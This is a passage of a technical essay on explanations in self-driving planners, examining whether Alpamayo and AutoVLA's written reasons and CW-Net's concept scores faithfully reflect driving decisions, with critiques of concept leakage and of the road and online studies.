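| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, changing the decision stated in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. The text therefore influences these models mostly through something other than the meaning a passenger would read in it.

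In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the stated reason barely changed the path, so the model apparently doesn't need the reason to plan its usual path. But changing the reason's meaning moved the path every time. Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest effect was only a fifth as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. I think that comparison is too harsh, since a car that can't see anything is an extreme case. Rewriting the stated decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane.

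The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this experiment was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning may have made the path sensitive to meaning. This is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, because the experiment compared just one pair of models.

Other researchers seem to disagree about Alpamayo, but mostly about emphasis. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reviews the VLADriveBench study, which concluded that reasoning shapes Alpamayo 1.5's actions but has no influence on ORION's. The table shows the same pattern. The paper also cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input and found that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the written reason changed as when it didn't. This is weaker evidence, because a large disturbance could change the written reason and the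 path separately.

All the experiments that edit text are also hard to interpret, because a planner that ignores a false sentence and relies on its cameras is doing what a passenger would want. These experiments can show whether the words affect the car's path, but not whether the words are true. If a pedestrian causes both the braking and the words "slowing for a pedestrian", the words name the real cause even if the path would have been the same without them. Testing whether they are true requires removing the pedestrian and checking whether the car still brakes.

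Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in the model's reason from 425 recorded cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

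A similar problem appeared even when nothing was edited. When Alpamayo 1.5's text announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. AutoVLA's path ended on the announced side in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes. AutoVLA's text therefore described its path well, even though the meaning of the text hardly influenced the path. Alpamayo's text did influence its path but was a poor description of it.

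The Alpamayo figure probably overstates the mismatch. Manalu and colleagues checked whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting direction, and Yu and colleagues warn that on a bend this can make ordinary lane-following look like a lane change. A car that nudges left on a road curving right will still end up to the right of its starting direction. But roads curve both ways, so on average the paths for "left" and "right" should still end in somewhat different places, and their typical end points differed by only one centimetre.

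Yu and colleagues judged 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand, taking the lanes into account. They first checked each reason against the video without looking at the path. A third of the reasons failed, usually because they cited something that wasn't there. For example, one reason was to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasons for staying in lane passed in 61 of 75 cases, while reasons for changing lanes passed in only 16 of 42. The path did not match 26 of the 100 reasons that passed.

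The model gave a sound reason and then acted on it in only 74 of 150 cases. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rate in everyday driving could be better, and one person made most of the judgements alone. Mismatches are still worth watching for, because 27% of the paths that departed from a sound reason were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that followed one. A safety driver who reads "keep lane" and feels the car drift has good reason to take over.

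### Answers to any question

The best argument for language is that it has no fixed vocabulary. A designer who builds a display of 20 labels has to decide in advance what might matter, and probably won't include steam from a manhole, which a language model can mention. A language model can also answer follow-up questions as varied as the ones people asked about the crash clips. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, cite an experiment in which answers to "why not?" questions helped people's understanding most, and a list of labels can't easily answer those.

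But a system that can answer any question can also be wrong about anything, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its correct ones. A faulty sensor label may show visible signs of error, such as flickering or contradicting itself, but users can't tell from the wording of a sentence about a vehicle in the lane whether the vehicle is there.

Models have difficulty answering "what if" questions about driving. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about causes in real driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, and put them to ten driving models and three general ones. Most of the questions had only two possible answers. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Driving models did 2 to 34 points worse than the general models they were built from, so learning to drive had apparently reduced their ability to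 explain.

The team also asked the models for the path the car would take if the light were red. Models that answered more questions correctly did not produce better paths. Some paths changed far too much, and others didn't change. With so few models, a modest relationship would be easy to miss, but a user can't assume that a model that answers questions about red lights well will stop at a red light. A test engineer can better find out what the car would do by changing the light to red in the recording and running the planner.

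Better training may narrow the gap, but the quality of the grading limits how much. A language model gave the scores behind NVIDIA's increase from 3.1 to 4.5. In a study by Foutter and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, people judged Alpamayo's reasons, and reinforcement learning often improved the paths but left the reasons the same or worse.

### Rudin's argument for models people can read

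Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that people should build models whose workings a person can follow, rather than build opaque ones and then try to explain them.

Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin showed two heat maps for a picture of a husky, one for the label "husky" and one for the label "flute", and they looked much alike. Such a map can show which parts of the picture the network used without showing why it labeled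 the picture a husky rather than a flute.

People usually put up with black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls this belief largely a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful measurements. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

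That example doesn't transfer easily to a car. A court record already comes in meaningful columns, while a camera produces millions of pixels, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can use those pixels to drive through a city. For images, Rudin proposes a network that decides by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, which is also the idea behind PW-Net. But in 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network can treat two image patches as similar even when they don't look similar to a person.

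Rudin's point about the 10% is also limited to explanations that try to copy a whole model. A safety driver wants to know why the car stopped this time, and the pedestrian test can establish that without a copy of the planner. But someone has to run the test, and a driver with only a second or two at the wheel can't. Rudin's case is therefore strongest for the people with the least time, who have to take the explanation on trust.

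A readable model may not help those people either. Omeiza and colleagues don't expect laypeople to understand interpretable models quickly. They suggest translating the output into plain language, which they say is easier when the model is interpretable. The translation could introduce errors, although an engineer could at least check it against the model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments on house prices in 2021. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them.

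Alpamayo writes its reason before it plans the path, but it isn't interpretable by Rudin's standard, because the path doesn't have to depend on that reason. Planning from the text alone would fix this, but "nudge left around the truck" doesn't contain enough detail to steer by. CW-Net's claim to be faithful rests on a different compromise, in which the path has to depend on a set of named concepts. An engineer can test that claim as in the pedestrian example, by changing the value of "close to cyclist" and seeing whether the path changes.

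## How a planner can be made to decide through named concepts

CW-Net builds on concept bottleneck models, which first turn the input into scores for a short list of named features and then work out the answer from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues made the design popular in 2020. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using features such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, and another identified birds using features such as wing colour. Both were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A doctor who noticed that the X-ray model had missed a bone spur could correct that one score and get a new grade.

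The survey *What's in the Bottle* (2026) counts two papers on such models in 2020 and 50 in 2025. PyC Team's *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a software guide, uses the example of a car that has to decide whether to cross while an ambulance is crossing. If *X* is the camera image, *C* the concepts and *Y* the decision, then

*p*(*Y* | *X*) = Σ *p*(*Y* | *C*) · *p*(*C* | *X*), summed over the possible values of *C*

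This holds only if the image affects the decision solely through the concepts. In that case, someone who knows the concept values learns nothing more about the decision from the image. The claim that CW-Net is faithful depends on this property.

Before CW-Net, *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) used a concept bottleneck to predict a vehicle's control commands. CW-Net adds one to a planner that engineers have already trained, much as the Prototype-Wrapper Network did with game-playing agents. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes how CW-Net works. Unless another source is named, the CW-Net figures here come from the first version of that preprint, dated 27 November 2024. Figures in the *Nature* paper, published in September 2026, may differ.

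### Choosing among 146 paths

The original planner doesn't see camera images. The perception system gives it a scene *s*, which contains the car itself, the other road users, the map and the route. The planner then works in five steps:

1. A trajectory generator *G* proposes 146 candidate paths.
2. A scene encoder *H* condenses the scene into a list of numbers, *h*.
3. A second encoder *E* combines *h* with each candidate path *τ*ᵢ to produce another list of numbers, *z*ᵢ = *E*(*h*, *τ*ᵢ).
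4. A reward layer *R* turns each *z*ᵢ into a single score, *r*ᵢ = *R*(*z*ᵢ).
5. The planner selects the path with the highest score.

The score estimates how closely a path resembles one a human driver would take. The team trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a scoring rule under which the experts' own choices score highest.

CW-Net changes only the fourth step. Engineers freeze *G*, *H* and *E*, which means that further training leaves their parameters alone. They remove *R* and put two new layers in its place. The first is a concept classifier *C*, which turns *z*ᵢ into probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The second is a new reward layer *R*′, which receives only those probabilities:

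*r*′ᵢ = *R*′(*C*(*z*ᵢ))

The car still takes the path with the highest score, and the dashboard shows the concept probabilities for that path as percentages.

Every candidate is already a complete path, so the concepts only need enough detail to select one, whereas a written reason needs enough detail to steer by.

Kenny and colleagues write that the method can be applied to any pretrained network, but a planner that generates a single path directly, as Alpamayo does, has no scoring layer to replace. In such a planner, a few concept scores would have to encode the whole shape of the path. The project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested on one type of planner, according to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

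### An invented choice between two paths

Suppose the planner has only two candidates, to continue or to stop, and three concepts. Suppose also that *R*′ is a weighted sum. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Weight in *R*′ | Probability if the car continues | Probability if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | +1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Close to another vehicle | −2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
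| Close to cyclist | −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Score** | | **−0.50** | **0.30** |

The score for continuing is 0.80 − 1.20 − 0.10 = −0.50, and the score for stopping is 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The car stops, and the dashboard shows the readings for the stopping path: 80% for "approaching stopped vehicle", 20% for "close to another vehicle" and 10% for "close to cyclist".

The entire difference between the two scores came from "close to another vehicle", which was low for the stopping path and high for the path the car rejected. "Approaching stopped vehicle" added 0.80 to both scores, so it did not affect the choice, and the car would still stop if an engineer set that concept to zero for both paths. A safety driver, however, would naturally conclude that the car stopped because of a stopped vehicle.

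Even when the planner decides entirely through its concepts, the concept with the largest number on the display may not be the reason for the decision. A display could fix this by comparing the chosen path with an alternative, such as continuing at the same speed, and showing the concept that contributed most to the difference. In the example, it would show "close to another vehicle". If *R*′ is more complicated than a weighted sum, the contributions are harder to separate, but an engineer can still change one concept at a time and recalculate the scores.

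### Training for two goals

CW-Net has to name the situation correctly and make the same choices as the original planner. Each goal has its own loss, a number that training is meant to reduce.

For the concepts, the team used labelled driving scenes and a focal loss. If *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, the standard form of this loss is

*L*(concepts) = −(1 − *p*)^*γ* log *p*

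The factor (1 − *p*)^*γ* shrinks the penalty for answers that are already nearly right. With *γ* = 2, a common setting, an answer with *p* = 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.001, and one with *p* = 0.3 receives about 0.59. This keeps the many easy examples from outweighing the rare, difficult ones.

For the driving, the team used a cross-entropy loss. If *b* is the path that the original planner chose,

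*L*(choice) = −log [exp(*r*′_*b*) / Σⱼ exp(*r*′ⱼ)]

This loss is small when CW-Net scores path *b* well above the others. Training reduces the average of the two losses, *L* = ½[*L*(concepts) + *L*(choice)].

Suppose the original planner in the invented example also chose to stop. The scores of 0.30 and −0.50 give stopping a probability of 0.69, so the choice loss is 0.37. If the scene's only label is "approaching stopped vehicle", the concept loss for the stopping path, averaged over the three concepts, is about 0.006. The average of the two losses is 0.19, and nearly all of it comes from the choice loss.

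CW-Net learns to copy the planner rather than the human experts, so it should copy the planner's mistakes too. This is deliberate, because an explanation module that corrected the driving would hide the behaviour people need explained.

The preprint reports concept training sets of 70.5 million to 423 million examples, while MIT News gives a figure of 130 million, with several labelled concepts in each scene.

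### A variant that leaves the driving alone

The preprint also describes a parallel variant, in which the concept classifier reads the same *z*ᵢ but the original reward layer *R* still chooses the path. The concept scores go only to the dashboard.

In this variant, the classifier can't change how the car drives, which would make it attractive to a company that has already tested its planner. But the explanations are post hoc, so the classifier may find signs of a nearby vehicle in *z*ᵢ even if *R* ignores them.

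Kenny and colleagues mention in a footnote that they used the parallel variant in one of their three road situations, the stop beside parked vehicles. In that case, they can't claim that the explanation is faithful because the planner decides through it. The explanation may still have been right, but it needs support from a test on the road.

A company might also try to explain its original planner by running the full CW-Net beside it and comparing their choices. Rudin's objection to imperfect copies would then apply, because the two planners sometimes choose different paths and CW-Net's concepts explain only its own choice. The full version's explanations are faithful to the car's planner only if CW-Net is that planner.

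### Good driving and poor labels

The team tested the driving on nuPlan, Motional's benchmark of recorded human driving. They used closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated car follows the planner's chosen path, so early mistakes affect what happens later. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge but somewhat weak at starting from a stop.

Adding CW-Net barely changed the planner's results. Kenny and colleagues report differences of less than 1% on every measure, though two distance errors in their results differ by 1.1% and 1.3%, both in CW-Net's favour. CW-Net picked the same path as the original planner about 94–95% of the time, while picking at random from 146 candidates would match less than 1% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be trivial, since neighbouring candidates can be nearly identical.

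The concept classifier did much worse on driving data that the team had kept out of training:

| Measure, averaged over concepts | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | Share of judgements that matched the labels |
| Precision | 23% | When the classifier reported a concept, how often the label agreed |
| Recall | 77% | When the label was there, how often the classifier reported it |
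| F1 score | 0.31 | Precision and recall combined, where 1 is perfect |

The classifier detects most of the situations it should, but it also produces many false reports. Accuracy is the least useful of these figures, because a classifier that never reported a rare concept would still be right nearly all the time.

The driving results can't make up for this. They show that CW-Net copies the planner well, but meaningless scores could do that too if they carried enough information about the paths.

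### Wrong four times in five

Precision for "approaching stopped vehicle" was 20%, meaning that about 20 of every 100 reports of a stopped vehicle came from scenes with that label. Some of the other 80 may have been correct if the labels were incomplete, but a driver should still expect most such reports to be false.

A classifier doesn't have to be very bad to have precision this low, because stopped vehicles are uncommon. If 200 of 10,000 moments of driving involve a stopped vehicle ahead, a classifier with the average recall of 77% detects 154 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 6.3% of the other 9,800 moments, it adds 617 false reports, so only 154 of its 771 reports (20%) are right. In heavy traffic, where 2,000 of the 10,000 moments might involve a stopped vehicle, 75% of the same classifier's reports would be right. (All these numbers are invented except the recall and the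 20%.) The display would be least reliable on a clear road, where an unexplained stop is most puzzling.

The percentages on the display can also mislead drivers. A driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle: 70%" will probably assume that such a reading is right seven times out of ten. If the classifier counts a concept as present when its percentage is above 50%, and the percentages are accurate, at least half of its reports should be correct. If only 20% were correct (a precision of 20%), the percentages would be much too high.

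The display can report the planner's score accurately even when the planner is wrong about the road. Suppose the road is empty and the display shows 70% for "There is a stopped vehicle ahead." The statement is false, but the display still shows the score the planner used, because the reward layer received exactly 0.70. A safety driver who looks up and sees an empty road has learned about a possible error in the planner, which could be more valuable than a correct label.

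But the driver will take the score to mean that the planner is reacting as if there were a stopped vehicle. She is right only if the score responds to stopped vehicles in particular. If four in five reports of a stopped vehicle come from scenes without one, the score may respond to something broader, such as any situation in which cars usually slow down.

Kenny and colleagues describe such a reading in two ways. The more cautious is that the planner matched the situation to training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", which follows from how they built CW-Net. The other is that the planner "incorrectly detected a stopped vehicle", which assumes that the score measures what its name suggests. The low precision is a reason to doubt that assumption.

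The team also acknowledges that CW-Net can't explain why a scene resembles those training scenes. A driver who sees the label doesn't know whether a shadow, a parked van or the shape of the junction produced it.

### What "causally faithful" covers

Tomov (2026), one of the CW-Net paper's two senior authors, explains the claim for Motional in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". Eoin Kenny, the paper's lead author, more modestly told MIT News that causal faithfulness provides "certain guarantees".

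Once the candidate paths exist, the design guarantees that the planner can prefer one to another only if their concept scores differ, so the scene can affect the choice among them only through those scores. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code, without running an experiment. Alpamayo lacks this guarantee because its path need not depend on its written reason.

Tomov's sentence is a broader claim than this, because the planner isn't the only part of the car that brakes. No concept triggered the emergency stop near the cyclist, and the Lab2Car layer can alter a path after the planner has used the concepts to choose it.

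The guarantee doesn't cover the list of candidates either. The generator proposes the paths before the classifier calculates any concepts. If all 146 candidates stop behind a parked van, the car will stop whatever the concepts are, and the true explanation is that the generator proposed no path around it. To find such a case, an engineer has to look at the candidates as well as the scores.

Perception errors, such as reporting steam as a solid object, don't break the guarantee, because "approaching stopped vehicle" may still accurately explain the planner's choice.

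CW-Net's concepts can cause the planner's choice without being good reasons to brake, so calling them "causal" doesn't imply that the network has learned what causes what on the road. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that concept bottleneck models learn statistical correlations in their training data. If experts in the recordings often slowed near parked delivery vans, a planner may learn to slow for vans without any information about why the experts did.

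### When scores carry more than their names

The most serious doubt about the guarantee comes from concept leakage, in which a score carries information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose "close to cyclist" is 0.31 for one path and 0.34 for another. A person would read both as "probably no cyclist", but the reward layer could learn that slightly higher values go with shorter paths and use the difference to decide when to stop. The decision would still depend entirely on the concept scores, even though it had nothing to do with cyclists.

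A few scores can carry a lot of hidden information. Three percentages, each rounded to a whole number, have just over a million possible combinations, which is more than enough to give each of 146 paths its own code.

In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. Their model had two concepts, whether a digit was a four and whether it was a five, and it had to judge whether the digit was odd or even. On digits that were neither four nor five, correct concept values would be "no" and "no" every time and would give no help. The model still did better than guessing, because the exact probabilities contained traces of the digit's shape. In the same year, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to examine concept bottleneck models and found that the concept scores often didn't depend on the part of the picture that the concept described. (Heat maps can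 mislead, so that evidence is weaker.)

CW-Net's training allows leakage because the two new layers learn together from the averaged loss, so training can improve the choice by adjusting the concept scores as well as the weights in *R*′. In the invented example, most of the remaining loss came from the choice. Training could reduce that loss by raising the "close to another vehicle" score for the path that continues, whether or not that path goes nearer to any vehicle.

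The concept scores almost inevitably carry information that the labels don't. Each label describes a type of scenario, which is the same for all 146 candidate paths. If the classifier reproduced the labels perfectly, every path would have the same concept scores and the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. But CW-Net picks the original planner's path about 94–95% of the time, so its scores must differ between paths in ways it didn't learn from the scenario labels.

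Some of those differences may be harmless. A path that passes close to a cyclist could reasonably get a higher "close to cyclist" score than one that keeps away. Other differences might reflect the length of the path or the car's speed, encoded under an unrelated concept name. The agreement figure can't be used to tell these two kinds of difference apart.

Poor concept accuracy combined with high agreement could be further evidence of leakage, or it could mean that CW-Net is reproducing the original planner's errors. Both planners work from the same *z*ᵢ. If the original planner mistakes a shadow for a stopped vehicle and stops, CW-Net is designed to report a stopped vehicle and stop too. The planners would then agree even though the label was wrong about the road.

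That explanation probably can't account for most of the false reports. A planner that stopped at every false report would hardly be competitive on nuPlan. So in most of these cases, either the score didn't make the car stop or the car had another good reason to slow down, such as a red light. Kenny and colleagues found on their test drives that the car tended to slow when the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50%. All of these results would follow if the score actually tracked whether the car should slow down. Such a score would predict braking well and let the planner drive competently, but it would be wrong about stopped vehicles most of the time.

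Engineers could test this hypothesis with data they already have by counting how many of the false reports of stopped vehicles occurred at red lights, junctions or crossings. If most did, the concept needs a broader name, such as "slowing situation", which would inform drivers better than "approaching stopped vehicle".

As a second test, engineers could make the concept labels meaningless by shuffling them between scenes, retrain the two new layers, and measure again how often CW-Net chooses the same path as the original planner. If it still did so about 94% of the time, the names would evidently place little restriction on how it decides. A large drop would be good evidence that the real concepts matter to the driving. Adebayo and colleagues used shuffled labels for a similar check on heat maps.

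Engineers could also round every concept probability to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer. Rounding would remove most of the room for hidden information, and a fall in agreement would measure how much the planner's choice depended on the fractional values. Rounding would probably also make the car undrivable, since many paths would have identical scores. The preprint's main results include none of these tests.

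Another remedy is to add an unnamed channel beside the concepts to carry information about the path that would otherwise be encoded under the wrong names. The dashboard could then show how much of each decision the named concepts account for. A safety driver who saw a figure of only 30% would know not to rely on them. However, CW-Net's planner would no longer decide solely through named concepts.

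### What confused concepts can reveal

Kenny and colleagues regard poor separation between concepts as informative about the planner. The encoders are frozen, so the classifier can only use distinctions that the planner's representation contains. If it can't separate scenes with a cyclist from scenes without one, the planner may not be separating them either. An accurate classifier trained directly on camera images would hide this weakness, because it would detect the cyclist whether or not the planner used that information.

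This is a good argument for reading the concepts from inside the planner, but a failure to separate two concepts can also come from the classifier, the labels or the loss. The preprint suggests that the cyclist score may be low because too few training scenes had cyclists or because the focal loss didn't work. It also reports that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

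Training a second classifier on the scene *s*, before the encoders process it, would help narrow down the cause. If that classifier recognised cyclists and the one reading *z*ᵢ did not, the encoders would probably be losing the information. If both failed, the engineer should check the input features and labels first. A larger classifier reading *z*ᵢ would also be worth trying, because the information might be present in a form that the original was too simple to extract.

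## Road tests of the concept display

In addition to taking offline measurements, Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net on a Motional test car and drove it with a safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher aboard. A display showed the concepts as percentages while the car moved.

The car ran an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner, which had "notable gaps", according to Tomov. This suited the experiment, because the planner made mistakes that an explanation could reveal. But these faults were big enough to turn up in a few test sessions, unlike the rare failures of a more mature planner.

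The passengers may have mattered too. An engineer in the car can tell the driver what a concept name means or whether 30% is a high reading. Safety drivers who work alone would have to work that out themselves.

### Where the car drove itself

Published accounts differ on where the tests took place. MIT News says the road tests were on a private track, while Tomov writes that the team collected data on a private test track and on public roads around Las Vegas. These accounts can both be right, because the preprint says the drives took place on a closed course or private lot, and The Rundown AI reports that a person drove the car manually while it recorded the public-road scenes. Those recordings were used in an online study.

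The three situations below took place on a closed course. The tests had a real car, a real planner and a driver with a job to do, which is more than any of the earlier explanation studies had, but they lacked the traffic of a naturalistic setting. The big advantage of the closed course was that the team could change the scene and drive up to it again, which nobody could responsibly do on the Las Vegas Strip.

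### A pickup zone and a traffic cone

In one situation the car stopped near a pickup zone. Kenny and colleagues attribute the stop to cars parked nearby, but a driver could easily mistake it for part of a pickup. A driver who makes that mistake will expect a stop at the next pickup zone even if the kerb is empty, and won't expect one beside a row of parked cars elsewhere.

The team used the parallel variant in this situation, so the concept score played no part in the stop. Changing the scene could confirm the explanation. If the car drives past the zone once the parked cars have gone, and stops beside parked cars where there is no zone, then the parked cars are the cause, whichever network fed the display.

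The traffic cone case is a better test because the team changed the scene. The car repeatedly stopped near a cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the problem. The display instead indicated a stopped vehicle, although there was none ahead. The car stopped again after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle.

The car stopped again after the cone was removed, so it didn't need the cone to stop and the driver's theory was wrong. This doesn't show that the display was right, because the car would also have stopped again if the planner had been reacting to a mark on the ground, a bend in the lane or an error in the map. The experiment supports each of these explanations equally.

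This objection matters because the concept has low precision. If the score responds to any situation where cars usually slow down, it would have been high at this spot whatever made the car stop. It would then be more accurate to read the display as "the planner treats this as a place to slow down" than as "the planner has detected a vehicle here".

An engineer could check whether the concept produced the stop by setting it to zero in the recorded data, as in the two-path example. Because the scene contained no vehicle to remove, the engineer would need to make further edits to find out what in it had raised the concept's value.

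The order of events also affects how much credit the display deserves. In Tomov's account, the cone was removed before the display supplied the explanation. The Rundown AI describes them in the reverse order. If the driver looked at the display and correctly predicted that the car would still stop without the cone, the explanation improved the driver's prediction. If the cone had already been removed, the driver had learned from that test that it wasn't the cause, and the display only suggested another one.

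### A cyclist reading below 1%

The driver who thought the planner had stopped the car for a cyclist made the most serious of the three mistakes, because it could have led to an injury. The display showed "close to cyclist" at under 1% throughout those approaches. Tomov reports that the driver noticed this and became more careful around the cyclist, before follow-up analysis traced the stops to the backup emergency brake.

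Accounts of the fault differ slightly. MIT News says the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov says the vehicle did detect him. The Rundown AI's account reconciles the two. It says the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner, which chose the car's path, was not set up to receive cyclist inputs.

The driver's caution was justified, but it is less clear that the reading justified it, because the cyclist concept had an F1 score of 0.00 in the team's own validation. A classifier can score that low only if it misses nearly every labelled cyclist or if its false reports far outnumber its correct ones. A reading below 1% next to a real cyclist suggests that this classifier was missing them.

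How much a low reading should change a driver's mind depends on how often it would appear if the planner were working properly. Suppose a driver is 90% sure that the planner takes cyclists into account, and that the reading is always low when it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) If a working planner would produce a low reading on only 5% of approaches, the driver's confidence should fall from 90% to 31%:

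0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.31

If the classifier recognises cyclists so rarely that even a working planner would produce a low reading on 95% of approaches, the same calculation gives 90%, and the driver learns almost nothing from a low reading.

The F1 score alone isn't enough to determine which of these applies. The team measured it on a planner that had no cyclist inputs, where even a perfect classifier would fail because it reads the concept from inside the planner. Too few training examples or an unsuitable loss would produce the same score. To find out, engineers would need to give the planner cyclist inputs, retrain it along with the classifier, and check whether the reading rises when a cyclist appears. Without that comparison, drivers have no evidence that the display can respond to a cyclist.

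If the "close to cyclist" score stayed near zero for every candidate path, CW-Net's design rules out that concept as the cause of the stop. The cyclist could still have affected the choice through another concept, for instance by raising the "approaching stopped vehicle" score, but the planner had no cyclist inputs and so couldn't respond to a cyclist. The display prompted someone to be suspicious, and the configuration and the analysis of the braking established the cause.

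That prompt could still be valuable. Anyone could have read the validation score as a warning before the drive, but a number in a results table doesn't make a driver cover the brake. A one-line briefing, "This planner has no cyclist inputs," would also get the driver to cover the brake, and it requires no glances away from the road. The display therefore has to improve on a briefing. Its advantage is that it might expose a gap that nobody had thought to put in the briefing.

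It is also a problem if the concept stays at zero after engineers repair the planner. Drivers would keep seeing a reading below 1% beside every cyclist and would take over from a car that was about to brake correctly.

### The first online study

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people, because a few drives can't show whether other people would draw the same conclusions from the display. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief about the car. Agreement averaged 5.46 without the explanations and 3.37 with them.

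The two averages differed by 2.09 points, an effect size of *d* = 1.58. *d* is the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers, which implies a spread of about 1.3 points. Researchers usually call a *d* above 0.8 large.

People were probably more divided than the averages suggest. The middle of the scale is 4, so 3.37 is only mild disagreement. If the answers followed a bell curve with that spread in both conditions, about 77% of people without explanations would have agreed with the driver. With explanations, about 20% would still have agreed, a quarter would have been neutral, and a little over half would have disagreed. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that many people can remain unpersuaded even when *d* is large.

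A bigger problem is that the question can't distinguish a persuasive display from a truthful one. Someone who reads that the car stopped for a cone, and then sees a display that names a stopped vehicle, has an obvious reason to doubt that explanation. The doubt shows that they understood the display and gave it some weight, but a display with invented percentages would probably have had much the same effect. The study is still good evidence that the concepts are understandable and persuasive.

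A participant could also reject a false belief without learning the true explanation. Someone who stopped blaming the cone and started blaming the sunlight would still be scored as a success. In the cyclist case, a person could correctly doubt that the planner had seen the cyclist without knowing that a backup system was braking.

A fairer test would include stops where the driver's first guess was right and the display was misleading. Such stops should be easy to find because the classifier is so prone to false reports. If explanations also reduced agreement with the driver in these cases, people would be following the display instead of using it to judge whether the driver's guess was right.

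### Predicting what the car will do

The version published in *Nature* added online studies in which participants made predictions, a task closer to a safety driver's job. According to The Rundown AI, one study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed responses from 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared the concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. The team reports that explanations improved predictions, including during surprising events in the 99-person study.

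| Study | Who took part | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on closed ground | Safety drivers, with an engineer and a researcher aboard | Beliefs about the cause of a stop, and caution afterwards |
| First online study | 120 people | Agreement with the driver's mistaken belief |
| Prediction study | 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts | Predictions of the car's behaviour |
| Situational-awareness study | 99 people | Predictions, with concepts compared with speed and steering |

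One objection to the first online study is that any extra numbers on a screen might make people pay closer attention. The comparison with speed and steering controls for this, because that group also receives numbers. The result therefore suggests that the concepts themselves carried useful information.

The concept display had an advantage, though, because its percentages refer to the path that the planner has just chosen, while speed and steering describe only what the car is doing now. Someone who sees "Approaching stopped vehicle" at 80% can guess that the car is about to slow down, even with no interest in its reasons. A harder test would compare the concepts with a line on the screen showing the planned path, which doesn't depend on a concept classifier. If people predicted the car's behavior equally well from the line alone, the concepts would add little for a driver, although an engineer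 might still want them.

The 99-person study is also limited because a person was driving in the Las Vegas recordings. If participants had to predict what the recorded car did next, the right answer was the human driver's decision. The planner learned to choose paths like those of human drivers, so the concepts could help participants predict that decision, but only where the planner and the driver agreed. Where the planner was about to make a mistake, the driver would have done something sensible, and a participant who correctly read the planner's mistake from the display would have got the answer wrong. If participants had to predict the planner's choice instead, the study could include its mistakes, but nobody saw the car carry them out.

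Surprising events in these recordings therefore differ from those on the test track. A human driver's sudden manoeuvre usually has a good reason somewhere in the scene, but a stop for a vehicle that doesn't exist has none. Safety drivers most need help with stops of that kind.

### What the drives can't establish

The team picked the three situations because something puzzling happened in them, and in each one the driver was wrong and the display helped. The preprint mentions a fourth event that the team left out. Cases chosen this way can show that the display can correct a mistaken belief, but not how often it does. A driver who spent a full day with the display would also see false reports of stopped vehicles while the car drove on normally, and might stop reading the display before it became useful.

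MIT News says that CW-Net's large training set lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The preprint reports low precision, which gives little support for that claim. The Rundown AI notes that the validation results accompanying the *Nature* paper also show classification errors. People have to trust the display at a glance, so its rate of false reports matters as much as its best examples.

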